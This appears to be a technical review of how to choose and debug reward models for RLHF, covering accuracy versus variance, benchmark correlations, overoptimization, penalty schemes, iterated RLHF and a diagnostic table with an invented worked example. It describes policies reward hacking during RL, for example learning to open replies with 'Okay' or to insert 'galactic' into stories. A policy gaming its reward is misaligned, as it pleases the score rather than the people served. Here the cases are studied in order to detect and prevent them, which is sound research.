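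The ensemble experiments described here used reward models of at most 7 billion parameters, and none came from a production system. At 70 billion parameters, an ensemble of five full models would need about 700 gigabytes for its weights. Ensembles that use less memory become much more attractive at that size, although the evidence for them comes from the smaller models.

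## Choosing a reward model before RL starts

A trainer who has varied the epochs, the loss and the seed may have a dozen reward models but only enough compute for one or two full RL runs. Most trainers choose by held-out accuracy. Since 2024, several groups have trained policies against a range of reward models to test whether accuracy, or some other measurement that takes little compute, predicts which reward model will produce the best policy.

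### Accuracy as a predictor

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison, Wang and colleagues compared four reward models with 13 or 70 billion parameters. They trained two on about 61,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback and two on a larger mix of datasets. They scored each model on RewardBench, used it to pick the best of 16 responses from Tulu 2 13B, and then used it as the reward for training Tulu 2 13B with PPO. The last column averages 11 tests, including GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

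| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 | GSM8K after PPO | All tests after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mix | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mix | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

The starting policy scored 46.0 on GSM8K and 56.8 overall. Replacing the 13B UltraFeedback reward model with the 70B one added five points on GSM8K but only 0.6 to the overall average. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the worst policy overall. This is weak evidence against RewardBench because only four models were compared, and a random ordering would disagree with the RewardBench ranking at least as strongly as the observed one does one time in six.

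The RL prompts also matter, because a reward model that works well on one set of prompts can evidently fail on another. When Ivison and colleagues used prompts from GSM8K's training set, their best run with a 70B reward model reached 62% on the test, while the 13B UltraFeedback reward model gave worse results with maths prompts than with UltraFeedback prompts. They later trained a Llama 3 8B policy against a 70B reward model and got an average score of 65.8. Adding maths and code prompts to the same setup lowered the average to 58.9, below the starting policy's 61.3.

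In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) made the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than the most accurate ones. They used PPO to train T5 policies of three sizes to answer factual questions, with separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They saved each reward model at many points in its training. The relevance models' accuracy ranged from 49% to 69%. In all three tasks, the best policy came from a reward model in the middle of the accuracy range.

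Noise could produce much of this pattern. Only one checkpoint per task can be the most accurate, so if the differences between policies are small and the measurements are noisy, the best-scoring policy will usually come from a different checkpoint. The separate reward models that graded the policies were noisy, with accuracies of only 70% to 78%. Chen and colleagues suggest that very accurate reward models make the policy overfit, but they didn't test this explanation separately. They also list their use of a single dataset and a single reward-model architecture as limitations.

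Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured the correlation itself. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same comparisons, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model served as the gold model for the other nine, giving 90 gold-proxy pairs. For each pair, they optimized a policy against the proxy and divided its gain in gold score by the gain from optimizing against the gold model directly.

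The Spearman correlation between RewardBench accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO without a KL penalty. Spearman's coefficient is 1 when two measures rank the models in the same order and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Policies trained against equally accurate proxies still differed widely. The 90 pairs reuse the same ten reward models, so they carry less information than 90 independent experiments.

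Accuracy would be enough if the proxy differed from a normally distributed gold score only by independent, normally distributed noise. As noted earlier, part of each gain in proxy score is then a real gain in gold score, and accuracy determines how much:

real share = sin²(π · (accuracy − 0.5)).

An accuracy of 70% gives a real share of 35%, and 80% gives 65%. Wen and colleagues computed the same relationship numerically and found that some of their proxies didn't follow it. With one gold model, heavier best-of-n selection hardly lowered any proxy's gold score. With another, it noticeably lowered nearly every proxy's gold score, even at similar accuracies. Accuracy measures how often a reward model is wrong, but not whether its errors are random or all lean in a direction the policy can exploit.

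### Benchmark scores, best-of-n and PPO

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tried to build a benchmark around how well the language model performs after RLHF. They trained language models with different reward models and had users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers, judge the trained models. Their benchmark contains 16,038 human votes and 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, each with 32 responses from the same model. They report that among the top reward models of the time, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse language models after training.

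Benchmarks can also rank the same reward models differently. Frick and colleagues measured 56% accuracy for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model and 61% for its 8-billion-parameter model on correct and incorrect answers from the same language model, but the larger model scores higher on RewardBench 2.

Best-of-n results are easier to predict. In *RM-Bench* (2024), reward models with higher RM-Bench scores brought larger gains when selecting answers to code and maths problems. In 2025, Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, across seven sets of tasks. The models' RewardBench 2 scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses.

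PPO gave a different result. The comparison of epochs above used four of the 17 PPO runs by Malik and colleagues. All 17 used a beta of 0.05 and started from the same policy, which averaged 54.1. DPO on the same preference comparisons reached 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, familiar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
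| Tulu base, trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu base, trained only on Skywork data | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

In the published scores for all 17 runs, RewardBench 2 and the PPO result have a Pearson correlation of about 0.72. Without the one reward model that scored 6.1, the correlation falls to about 0.2. Among the nine models in the top row it is slightly negative, but their policies differ by only 1.2 points, so there is little difference to predict. The benchmark can therefore rule out a broken reward model but can't rank the decent ones.

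The bottom row is more worrying for anyone who downloads a highly rated reward model. These three had the highest benchmark scores and picked the best responses, yet two of the policies trained with them finished less than two points above the starting policy. Lowering beta to 0.0325 did not close the gap. The mismatch occurred within one model family, since Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct both descend from Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. Scores on RewardBench, RM-Bench and the benchmark by Frick and colleagues did not reveal the problem either.

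The cause is unclear. The Llama-based models were good at choosing among the starting policy's responses, so the problem must come from PPO itself or from the text that PPO moves the policy towards. In a separate test with 977 prompts, Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, which might push a Tulu policy in an unhelpful direction. Three reward models built on one base are weak evidence for a general rule, but applying a top-scoring reward model's training recipe to the policy's own base model is still a sensible choice because it takes little extra work.

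Newer benchmarks haven't solved the problem. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, reports a Spearman correlation of 0.37 between its scores and results after PPO, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two older personalized benchmarks. All the paper's coefficients are multiples of 1/35, which is consistent with a sample of six reward models. With so few, a correlation of 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

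### Why an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly

Accuracy records only which response scores higher, but RL also depends on how much higher. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to one policy's responses to one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two random responses:

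reward variance = ½ · average of (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))².

In the simplest kind of policy, each response has its own adjustable number, or logit, that sets its probability. The gradient of the average reward with respect to that logit is

push on y = probability of y · (score of y − average score).

If all the responses the policy is likely to write have nearly the same score, every push is close to zero.

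Suppose a policy gives answers A, B and C 33% of the time each, and D, a garbled answer, 1% of the time. Two reward models rank them correctly as A, B, C, D. One spaces the scores evenly, while the other gives A, B and C similar scores and D a much lower one.

| Response | Probability | Even scores | Bunched scores | Push, even | Push, bunched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 3 | 3.0 | 0.337 | 0.043 |
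| B | 33% | 2 | 2.9 | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| C | 33% | 1 | 2.8 | −0.323 | −0.023 |
| D | 1% | 0 | 0 | −0.020 | −0.029 |

Both models are 100% accurate and use the same range of scores, but the reward variance is 0.70 for the even scores and 0.09 for the bunched ones. If the even scores are the true quality, training on the bunched scores at first raises quality about a tenth as fast as training on the even ones. A good part of the training signal from the bunched scores goes into suppressing an answer that the policy almost never writes.

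Razin and colleagues prove that this slowness persists beyond the first step. The time needed for any fixed gain in average reward grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time ten times as long, and the actual time can be much longer. They also prove that a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can beat a perfectly accurate one for a limited time, if it scores one excellent response far above all others. That proof covers only policies with a separate logit for each response.

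Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM as the gold model and trained five reward models on mixtures of UltraFeedback responses and responses sampled from the policy, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. They made a sixth by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. All the models' scores were on a common scale. The table leaves out two of the mixtures.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's samples | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
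|---|---|---|---|
| Policy samples for all prompts | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Policy samples for half the prompts | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| UltraFeedback responses only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold model | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

After one epoch of training with RLOO, reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the gain in gold score. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's samples and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback. The squeezed model raised the gold score much more slowly than the less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, training with a proxy raised the gold score more than training with the gold model, whose variance was lower. In longer runs, though, the gold score levelled off sooner with a proxy and could then decline.

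These correlations come from six reward models, and the squeezed one strongly influences them. The five trained models rank in the same order by reward variance as by accuracy on the policy's samples, so the experiment can't show which of the two made some of them better than others. It does show that variance matters in the artificial case where someone compresses a perfect model's scores.

High variance alone isn't enough either. Razin and colleagues also trained Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies against four public reward models. One of these, with a RewardBench score of 65.4, had the highest reward variance for every policy. Training against it raised its own score the most, but it was too inaccurate for the gold score to rise by as much. The best reward model depended on the policy. In the Pythia experiment, the average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain in gold score better than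 either alone, with a correlation of 0.94.

### How scale and the RL algorithm change the effect

Multiplying every score by ten multiplies the reward variance by 100 without adding information, so variances are comparable only when the reward models are on a common scale. If the variance is low only because the scores are small, the trainer can easily fix it by multiplying the scores or lowering beta. Even without that fix, uniformly small scores slow training less than the theory predicts, because the theory assumes plain gradient steps and the Adam optimizer rescales gradients.

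With a KL penalty, narrow score gaps limit how strongly the final policy prefers the better answer, as well as how quickly it learns. In the four-answer example with beta at 1, the ideal policy writes A 7.4 times as often as C under the even scores but only 1.2 times as often under the bunched ones. Multiplying the bunched scores by ten would restore the gaps between A, B and C, but it would also put D 28 points below C, so a single garbled answer could dominate a batch.

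GRPO removes most of the difference by dividing by the standard deviation. If a group contains A, B and C once each, both reward models produce the same normalised values of 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Adding D changes the bunched values to 0.66, 0.58, 0.50 and −1.73, so the policy learns little from the group except to avoid D. With 16 responses per group, D appears in about 15% of groups. The division also enlarges noise, so it helps only when the reward model ranks close responses correctly.

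Best-of-n depends only on how the reward model orders responses, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it, even if the scores are close together. This is one likely reason why accuracy predicts results better for best-of-n than for PPO. Another, according to Wen and colleagues, is that best-of-n stays closer to the starting policy.

### Screening the candidates

The measurements below run from least to most expensive, and a trainer can drop candidates after each one.

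The first checks are log loss and accuracy on held-out data, with accuracy split by strength of preference. Errors on strong preferences are a clearer warning than errors on weak ones. The test prompts should come from the same source as the RL prompts, because Wen and colleagues found that rewriting the test prompts weakened the link between accuracy and PPO results. It also helps to look at the reward model's worst category, since *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that pessimistic evaluations predict the policy's performance better than averages do.

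In experiments by Wen and colleagues, a measure of how well the model's confidence matches how often it is right was almost unrelated to the results, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO. This is a weak argument against log loss, because best-of-n ignores the scale of the scores, and their PPO runs had no KL penalty, so the scale could not change the balance between penalty and reward. Held-out pairs can still miss faults that appear only on the current policy's text, or any bias the labelers share.

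To measure a reward model's accuracy on the policy's own samples, the trainer has the starting policy write several responses to each of a few hundred RL prompts, then gets people or a strong model to compare them. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on the policy's samples produced poor policies and tended to cause reward hacking. Wen and colleagues got mixed results. Switching from RewardBench's responses to the policy's own raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but lowered it from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n.

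The choice of pairs also matters. Under PPO, Wen and colleagues got the best predictions from pairs that compared a highly ranked response with a middling one, probably because PPO soon makes most responses fairly good. Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.67, but had no significant advantage under PPO when the annotation cost was the same. Even well-chosen samples come from the starting policy, so they can't reveal errors on text the policy writes only later in training.

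Measuring the spread of scores within a prompt requires no labels. The trainer scores 16 responses to each prompt, computes the standard deviation for each prompt, and divides it by the standard deviation of the same reward model's scores on a shared set of responses from many language models. It also helps to record the share of prompts with almost no spread, because those prompts contribute little to training unless scores are normalised per prompt. A large spread can come from noise or from a strong sensitivity to length, so the trainer should use this measurement only to choose between candidates of similar accuracy. Checking how closely scores follow length within each prompt will catch spread caused by length, which is a common false positive.

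The same samples can be used for best-of-n selection. Each candidate reward model selects the response it scores highest, and a judge with a different base model and different training data compares the selected responses with random ones. If a program can check the answers, it is a better judge. Always selecting the longest response gives a useful baseline. The quality of the selected responses should be plotted against n, because a downturn in the curve shows overoptimization early. Frick and colleagues saw this downturn by n = 32 for many reward models on a set of coding problems.

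Best-of-n needs prompts on which the policy sometimes fails. Malik and colleagues tried stronger models as generators, but so many of the 16 answers were correct that the choice among them revealed little about the reward model. The test also covers only answers close to the starting policy, with a KL divergence of at most 1.8 nats for n = 16, and does not measure the scale or spread of the scores. It would have ranked the three Llama-based reward models at the top.

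Only a short RL run can expose that kind of mismatch. Two or three candidates should be left, and each should train the actual policy on the actual prompts with the planned algorithm, after their rewards are rescaled so that beta has the same effect for each. The trainer should compare the policies at equal KL as well as after equal numbers of steps, since a reward model with a wide spread moves the policy faster. In the experiments by Razin and colleagues, more accurate reward models usually reached a given gold score at a lower KL. Each candidate also needs a second RL run with a different seed.

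*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that judging a reward model through RL is noisy and depends on choices such as the algorithm and compute budget. If human approval is used both to train the reward model and to grade the policy, the reward model and the evaluation can also fail in the same way, so some tests should have verifiable answers. The tests should also cover several skills, because when Ivison and colleagues trained for longer, AlpacaEval scores kept improving while GSM8K and instruction-following scores fell.

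A short run also favours reward models that produce quick gains, even if their policies decline later, so the trainer should keep the runner-up in case the long run fails. If the candidates tie, as the nine Tulu-based models nearly did, the smallest is a sensible choice because it needs the least compute.

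## What reward-model faults do to the policy during RL

A fault in the scores reaches the policy through differences between responses to the same prompt. In one small RL step, the average amount of any feature in the policy's responses changes by roughly

change in feature = step size · covariance of the feature with the reward,

where the covariance compares responses within each prompt.

Suppose a policy writes four responses equally often, with 0, 4, 8 and 12 list items and true quality of 1, 2, 2 and 1, so list items and quality are uncorrelated. If the reward model mistakenly adds 0.1 points per item, the covariance between list items and reward is 2.0, and a step of size 0.1 adds about 0.2 items to the average response. Quality also rises, because its covariance with the same reward is 0.25. An independent judge would therefore report progress even though the policy is also learning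 to add list items that don't improve its responses.

### Forecasting the response to an edited reward model

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested this formula by deliberately putting faults into reward models. They began with 3,000 training pairs and added 2,997 in which one response was a copy of the other with something deleted: headers and bold text, list markers, a closing summary, a list of resources, or a random sentence. They trained nine Qwen3-1.7B reward models on these 5,997 pairs, changing only the labels. The control model's labels were the original reward model's probabilities, sigmoid(gap). To make a feature worth d points more, they changed the label to sigmoid(gap + d) on pairs where that feature had been deleted from one response.

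The edits only partly took effect. For headers, Wang and colleagues aimed for a change of 4 points in either direction, about 1.85 standard deviations of the original model's scores. On the policies' own responses, they measured changes of 0.45 to 0.87.

The policies were also Qwen3-1.7B models, and six of them had already trained for 600 steps with RLOO. The researchers trained each of these six for 50 more steps against the control, then branched it into nine runs of 200 steps, one per reward model. Before these 54 runs, they sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from every policy, computed each feature's covariance with the difference between the edited and control scores, and fixed their forecasts and main analyses.

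Under two edited models, 48% and 30% of responses reached the length limit, compared with 2% to 3% under the control. The main analysis excludes both models, following a rule set in advance, although including them hardly changed the accuracy of the feature forecasts. The table covers the other six. The paper defines "rent" as the original reward model's score minus a gold score, which is the average of the scores from two Skywork-Reward-V2 models.

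| Forecast | Steps 20–30 | Steps 160–200 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each feature, where all six policies had the same forecast | 18 of 20 right | 20 of 20 right |
| Share of the change in headers, lists and length explained | 81% | 82% |
| Ranking of the edited models by rent (Spearman) | 0.94 | −0.77 |
| Same ranking in three policies trained with GRPO | 0.89 | −0.83 |

The features were predictable, but the effect on quality was predictable only at first. One edited model, which lowered the value of headers and raised that of list markers, had the best forecast for rent. In steps 20–30, its policies' gold score was 0.01 standard deviations above the control's. In steps 160–200, it was 0.22 below, the worst of the six. A 30-step trial would have ranked these reward models in almost the reverse order, so a trial run should reach roughly the KL divergence planned for the full run.

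The cause of the reversal is unresolved. In an exploratory analysis, late rent correlated with the extra KL divergence each policy had accumulated (0.77 to 0.89). Wang and colleagues then tested equal increases and decreases in the value of formatting. As predicted, the policies moved further in KL after the decreases, but the correlation between that distance and the gold score was −0.35, weaker than the −0.5 they had set as their criterion.

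Wang and colleagues got more reassuring results when they replaced the reward model with each of three better ones, trained on 20,000 or 80,000 pairs. Rent fell and the gold score rose under all three. Their predicted order still held at step 200, but this is weak evidence because three models would fall into that order by chance one time in six. Length and formatting also increased under all three, so longer answers alone don't show that a reward model is faulty, although the gold models may also favor longer answers.

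The experiment also shows why a list of suspect features is a poor substitute for scoring real samples. A forecast based only on the measured values of headers, lists, summaries and resource lists explained 50% of the change, but only 7% of the change in length. Longer responses with headers had also gained reward, which the four features did not capture.

### Stretched scores

Extra epochs and large margins widen the gaps between scores. We can infer from the RL objective that this moves the policy further, and Wang and colleagues provide experimental evidence that wider gaps have this effect. Their edited models had up to 1.56 times the control's within-prompt spread, and RLOO doesn't divide by that spread. When they repeated the runs on three policies with equal spreads, the length added relative to the control under the three widest-spread models fell from 134 tokens to 68. They had required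 the increase to halve, so the result missed their criterion by one token. Part of the drop came from the control policies, which wrote 15 to 22 tokens more than before.

Equalizing the spread didn't stop the ranking by rent from reversing, so scale was only part of the problem. Wang and colleagues describe the spread as an effective learning rate. Optimizers such as Adam rescale gradients, so with them more of the effect would come from the KL penalty's smaller weight relative to the reward.

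They also tested beta directly by raising the value of headers and list markers and training three policies for 400 steps. The table shows the fitted change in the number of headers, bold passages and list markers per response.

| Beta | Initial change per step | Eventual change | Time constant, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.150 | 7.4 | 42 |
| 0.005 | 0.122 | 6.0 | 28 |
| 0.01 | 0.137 | 3.9 | 17 |

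Raising beta limits how far the policy eventually moves but does little to slow its first steps. Increasing beta from 0.0025 to 0.01 left the initial speed almost unchanged and reduced the eventual change to 0.53 of its former size. For small changes, the ideal-policy formula predicts a reduction to 0.25. Wang and colleagues suggest that finite steps or clipping act like an extra KL coefficient of about 0.0065, which would give a ratio of (0.0025 + 0.0065) / (0.01 + 0.0065), or 0.55. In their later test, the extra coefficient was 0.0029 when formatting gained value and zero when it lost value, so a fixed number is not a sound basis for planning a run.

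Lambert notes that a sudden, very large KL divergence can also indicate a bug or a broken model. A trainer should rule these out before attributing the divergence to the reward scores.

### Errors that spread through the responses

A reward model that memorizes labels may give a high score to an incidental phrase. The phrase can be too rare to affect held-out accuracy and still become common in the policy's responses. Suppose it appears in 0.1% of responses and each RL step multiplies its odds by 1.05. It takes about 47 steps to reach 1%, a level few people would notice, and about 142 to reach 50%. If a larger reward advantage multiplies the odds by 1.10 per step, the phrase reaches 50% in about 72 steps.

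Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues recorded this kind of spread in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, 2026). The two tasks were clinical counselling, with a Bradley-Terry reward model based on psychologists' judgments, and story writing, with a public reward model based on human preferences. Each run lasted 200 steps of 512 responses. When the reward model was the only reward, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

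Their remedy, Dynalize, adds penalties while the policy trains:

1. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses, two from each of 16 prompts, with their scores. It looks for undesirable patterns among the responses that RL is reinforcing.
2. It can propose one new penalty if the pattern appears under at least two prompts.
3. A smaller model checks every response against the active penalties, and each match costs 0.5 points.
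4. A penalty lapses when none of the sampled responses triggers it.

The table compares the runs on MindEval (a benchmark of mental-health support conversations) and EQ-Bench Creative Writing. The last column gives the reward model's average score from step 150 on.

| Task and reward | Best checkpoint | Step 200 | Late reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
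| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

In both tasks, the run with the higher reward-model score had the worse benchmark result. Stopping the ordinary run at its best checkpoint would have recovered about three quarters of the final difference. But Baldo and colleagues used the benchmark itself to find that checkpoint, so a trainer needs an independent score during the run to do the same.

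The experiment shows that these patterns spread when nothing penalizes them and that penalizing them helps, but it doesn't show that memorized labels caused them. The psychologists may have preferred replies with a conversational opening, or such openings may have been more common in better replies. The earlier experiment with flipped labels gives more direct evidence that label errors harm a policy, but it didn't track individual phrases. It is therefore plausible that a memorized phrase leads to a repeated opening, but neither experiment shows the whole sequence.

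Any such penalty works only while some responses in a group lack the pattern, because a deduction shared by the whole group cancels in GRPO and RLOO. If eight of 16 responses contain the pattern, a 0.5-point penalty lowers their rewards by 0.5 relative to the other eight. If all 16 contain it, the penalty has no effect. Once every story mentions the galaxy, training may have to restart from an earlier checkpoint before a penalty can work.

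Baldo and colleagues also report that reward hacking continued after they retrained the reward model on the patterns Dynalize had found, apparently because other faults remained for the policy to exploit. Reward hacking also continued in training on multi-turn conversations. Dynalize still did better than the reward model alone in both settings.

### Groups without a useful signal

When responses in a group get nearly identical scores, the policy has little to learn from, and dividing by the scores' standard deviation can amplify noise. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports such clustering, especially late in RL, when the responses had become more alike. The cause could be a reward model that no longer distinguishes good responses or a policy that no longer varies its responses.

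Chang and colleagues tested the effect of dividing by the group's standard deviation in Rufus-Air's search stage, where a language model graded the answers. In a group of 16 with one success, the success gets a normalized advantage of 3.75 whether it beat the failures by 1 point or by 0.1. That is nearly four times the advantage of a success in an evenly split group. In a paired comparison on held-out questions, the run without the division scored 55.8 to 64.8, and the run with it scored 49.7 to 58.7. The experiment shows the problem for a noisy judge. Extending the result to a scalar reward model is an inference, based on the same arithmetic.

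### Offsets, length penalties and a chosen stopping point

If a trainer replaces the reward model partway through a PPO run and the new one has a different zero point, the value function has to adjust to the new offset, the same problem described earlier. This follows from the algorithm, but none of the experiments in this section isolates its effect on a policy.

Offsets in the reward model's scores cancel in RLOO and GRPO, but the zero point still matters when a reward rule refers to it. Chang and colleagues trained the last stage of Rufus-Air with GRPO against Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. For over-long responses, they subtracted a penalty that grew linearly with length, but only when the raw score was positive. I infer from this rule that shifting the raw scores down by five points would let some long responses avoid the penalty, even though the shift wouldn't change how the reward model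 ranks responses.

They compared three sources of prompts before the final run. The reward model separated the chosen and rejected responses most widely in HelpSteer3, by an average of 6.65 points, compared with 4.18 in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. But during RL on HelpSteer3 prompts, the reward rose slowly, and scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. A wide gap between the responses in a dataset evidently doesn't guarantee a useful signal on the policy's own responses. Training on unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts made coding and instruction following worse, so they removed broken examples and used the remaining 75,815 prompts in the final run. Prompts with complex constraints and tool-use prompts were unsuitable because the reward model couldn't score responses to them reliably.

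Chang and colleagues kept the checkpoint from iteration 29. Its win rate on difficult Arena-Hard v2 prompts was 89.1%, up from 83.1% before this stage. Scores on three monitored tests of mathematics and instruction following changed by at most 1.3 points. The same Skywork model produced both reward curves during training, one on training prompts and one on Arena-Hard prompts, so the curves can show whether a gain extends to new prompts but can't reveal a fault in the reward model. The evidence that the run stopped in time comes from the other benchmarks and from Arena-Hard's separate judge.

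### Repeated rounds of RLHF

When a policy's responses no longer resemble the reward model's training data, the standard remedy is to label the new responses, retrain the reward model and run RL again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated this cycle four times with a 410-million-parameter policy. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions, labelled by a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters and trained for five epochs. PPO then ran for 6,000 steps with a beta of only 0.0001, which allowed a great deal of overoptimization.

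In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive with every way of choosing the data, as long as each round restarted from the original policy. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked better than training on the latest round alone or on a mixed sample of the same size, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. Pooling also gave the final reward model four times as much data, which probably explains more of its advantage than the inclusion of data from earlier policies. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained.

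Combining the reward models from successive rounds worked less well than pooling the data. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging their scores or their weights did about as well as using the latest model alone. One reason may be that if only the fourth model penalizes a new trick, its score is just a quarter of the mean, and the other three may still reward the trick. With 160-million-parameter models, taking the mean or the minimum of the scores worked considerably better and approached the results of pooled data by the fourth round.

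The choice of starting policy mattered more. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy and used mixed samples of the data, the policy overoptimized in the second round and didn't recover. Its average gold score was zero or lower in rounds three and four. Starting partway between the previous policy and that policy's own starting point gave steady improvement on average, but the most badly overoptimized seeds still didn't recover. A better reward model can't easily fix a policy that has stopped producing varied responses, because RL needs some good samples to reinforce.

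### Updating the reward model with the policy's hidden states

Huang and colleagues propose updating the reward model during RL without new labels. Their method, R2M, feeds the policy's last-layer hidden states to the reward model through a small attention module. After each policy update, R2M pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, treats the higher-scoring one as preferred, and trains only the attention module and the scoring layer. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3 8B trained with RLOO.

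| Reward model | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 22.9% | 1,899 |
| Fixed | 28.4% | 2,186 |
| Scoring layer updated on its own choices | 31.0% | 2,150 |
| R2M with noise instead of hidden states | 25.4% | 2,276 |
| R2M | 34.5% | 2,011 |

The noise test suggests that the hidden states carry useful information. The reward model's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs also rose from 72.3% to 78.6%, which is surprising because no one supplied new preferences. However, if the reward model scores the longest response highest, that response becomes the winner in the next training pair, and the update reinforces the bias toward length. Responses were shorter in this experiment, which suggests that this didn't happen, but the result comes from the method's developers.

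R2M also includes a loss meant to spread out clustered scores. It standardizes the scores in each group, turns them into probabilities with a softmax, and lowers their entropy. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves the standardized scores unchanged, so widening the spread alone doesn't lower the loss. The loss mainly favours groups in which one response stands out. Huang and colleagues argue that its gradient is zero for identical responses, but standardization gives responses that differ only by a little noise the same spread as any others. The loss still helped in practice, since removing it lowered the win rate from 34.5% to 32.3%.

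### From symptom to cause

The same symptom can come from the reward model, the policy or a coding error. Most of the tests in this table are inferences from the mechanisms above, and they take little compute compared with another RL run.

| Symptom | Likely upstream causes | Test that separates them | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward rises, independent score stays flat | Bias in the labels, or errors from a finite sample | Score the responses with a reward model trained on different pairs. A shared bias raises both scores | Return to the best checkpoint and label the policy's recent responses |
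| KL divergence jumps | Wider scores than planned, longer responses, or a bug | Rescore the starting policy's samples and compare their spread with the planned one. Check KL per token, and check that KL is zero before training | Fix any bug, then rescale the scores or raise beta |
| Length keeps growing | Reward for length, or too high a score for cut-off responses | Compare score with length within each prompt, then score finished responses and cut-off copies | Add a length penalty, or lower the fixed score for cut-off responses |
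| Many responses open the same way | Reward for the phrase, or a policy that has lost variety | Delete the opening and rescore | Penalize the phrase before it fills whole groups. If the score doesn't drop, return to a more varied checkpoint |
| Spread within groups collapses | Scores that bunch together, or nearly identical responses | Rescore a fixed, varied set of responses, and measure how similar the new ones are | For bunched scores, label close pairs from the policy. For identical responses, stop or go back |
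| Seeds end with very different policies | A fault that only some runs find, or unstable optimization | Score all the policies' responses with the same independent judge, and look for patterns that only the worse seeds share | Penalize a shared pattern. Otherwise lower the learning rate or use larger batches |

Deletion tests can mislead when features overlap. For the policies of Wang and colleagues, deleting headers and bold text lowered the reward by 0.17 standard deviations and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.03, but deleting all three lowered it by 0.49. Testing each feature alone would have greatly understated the effect of formatting on the reward. It is safer to test deleting suspect features together as well as separately.

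### A worked diagnosis

The numbers in this example are invented. A team trains a policy with RLOO and a beta of 0.05, which it chose for an earlier reward model. The team trained the new reward model for two epochs. Every 100 steps, an independent judge compares the policy with its starting point on 500 prompts.

| Step | Reward | Judge's win rate | KL (nats) | Tokens | Opens with "Great question" |
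|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 50% | 0 | 310 | 2% |
| 100 | 1.2 | 58% | 6 | 335 | 3% |
| 200 | 2.1 | 59% | 14 | 370 | 9% |
| 300 | 3.4 | 52% | 41 | 560 | 48% |

The difference between steps 100 and 200 is well within sampling error, since a win rate from 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The drop at step 300 is more likely to be real.

The team first rescores samples from the starting policy. The within-prompt standard deviation of the scores is 2.0 with the new reward model, up from 1.0 with the old one, so a beta of 0.05 now has the same effect as 0.025 did before. The larger reward scale explains why the policy moved so fast, but not why it started opening its responses with the same phrase.

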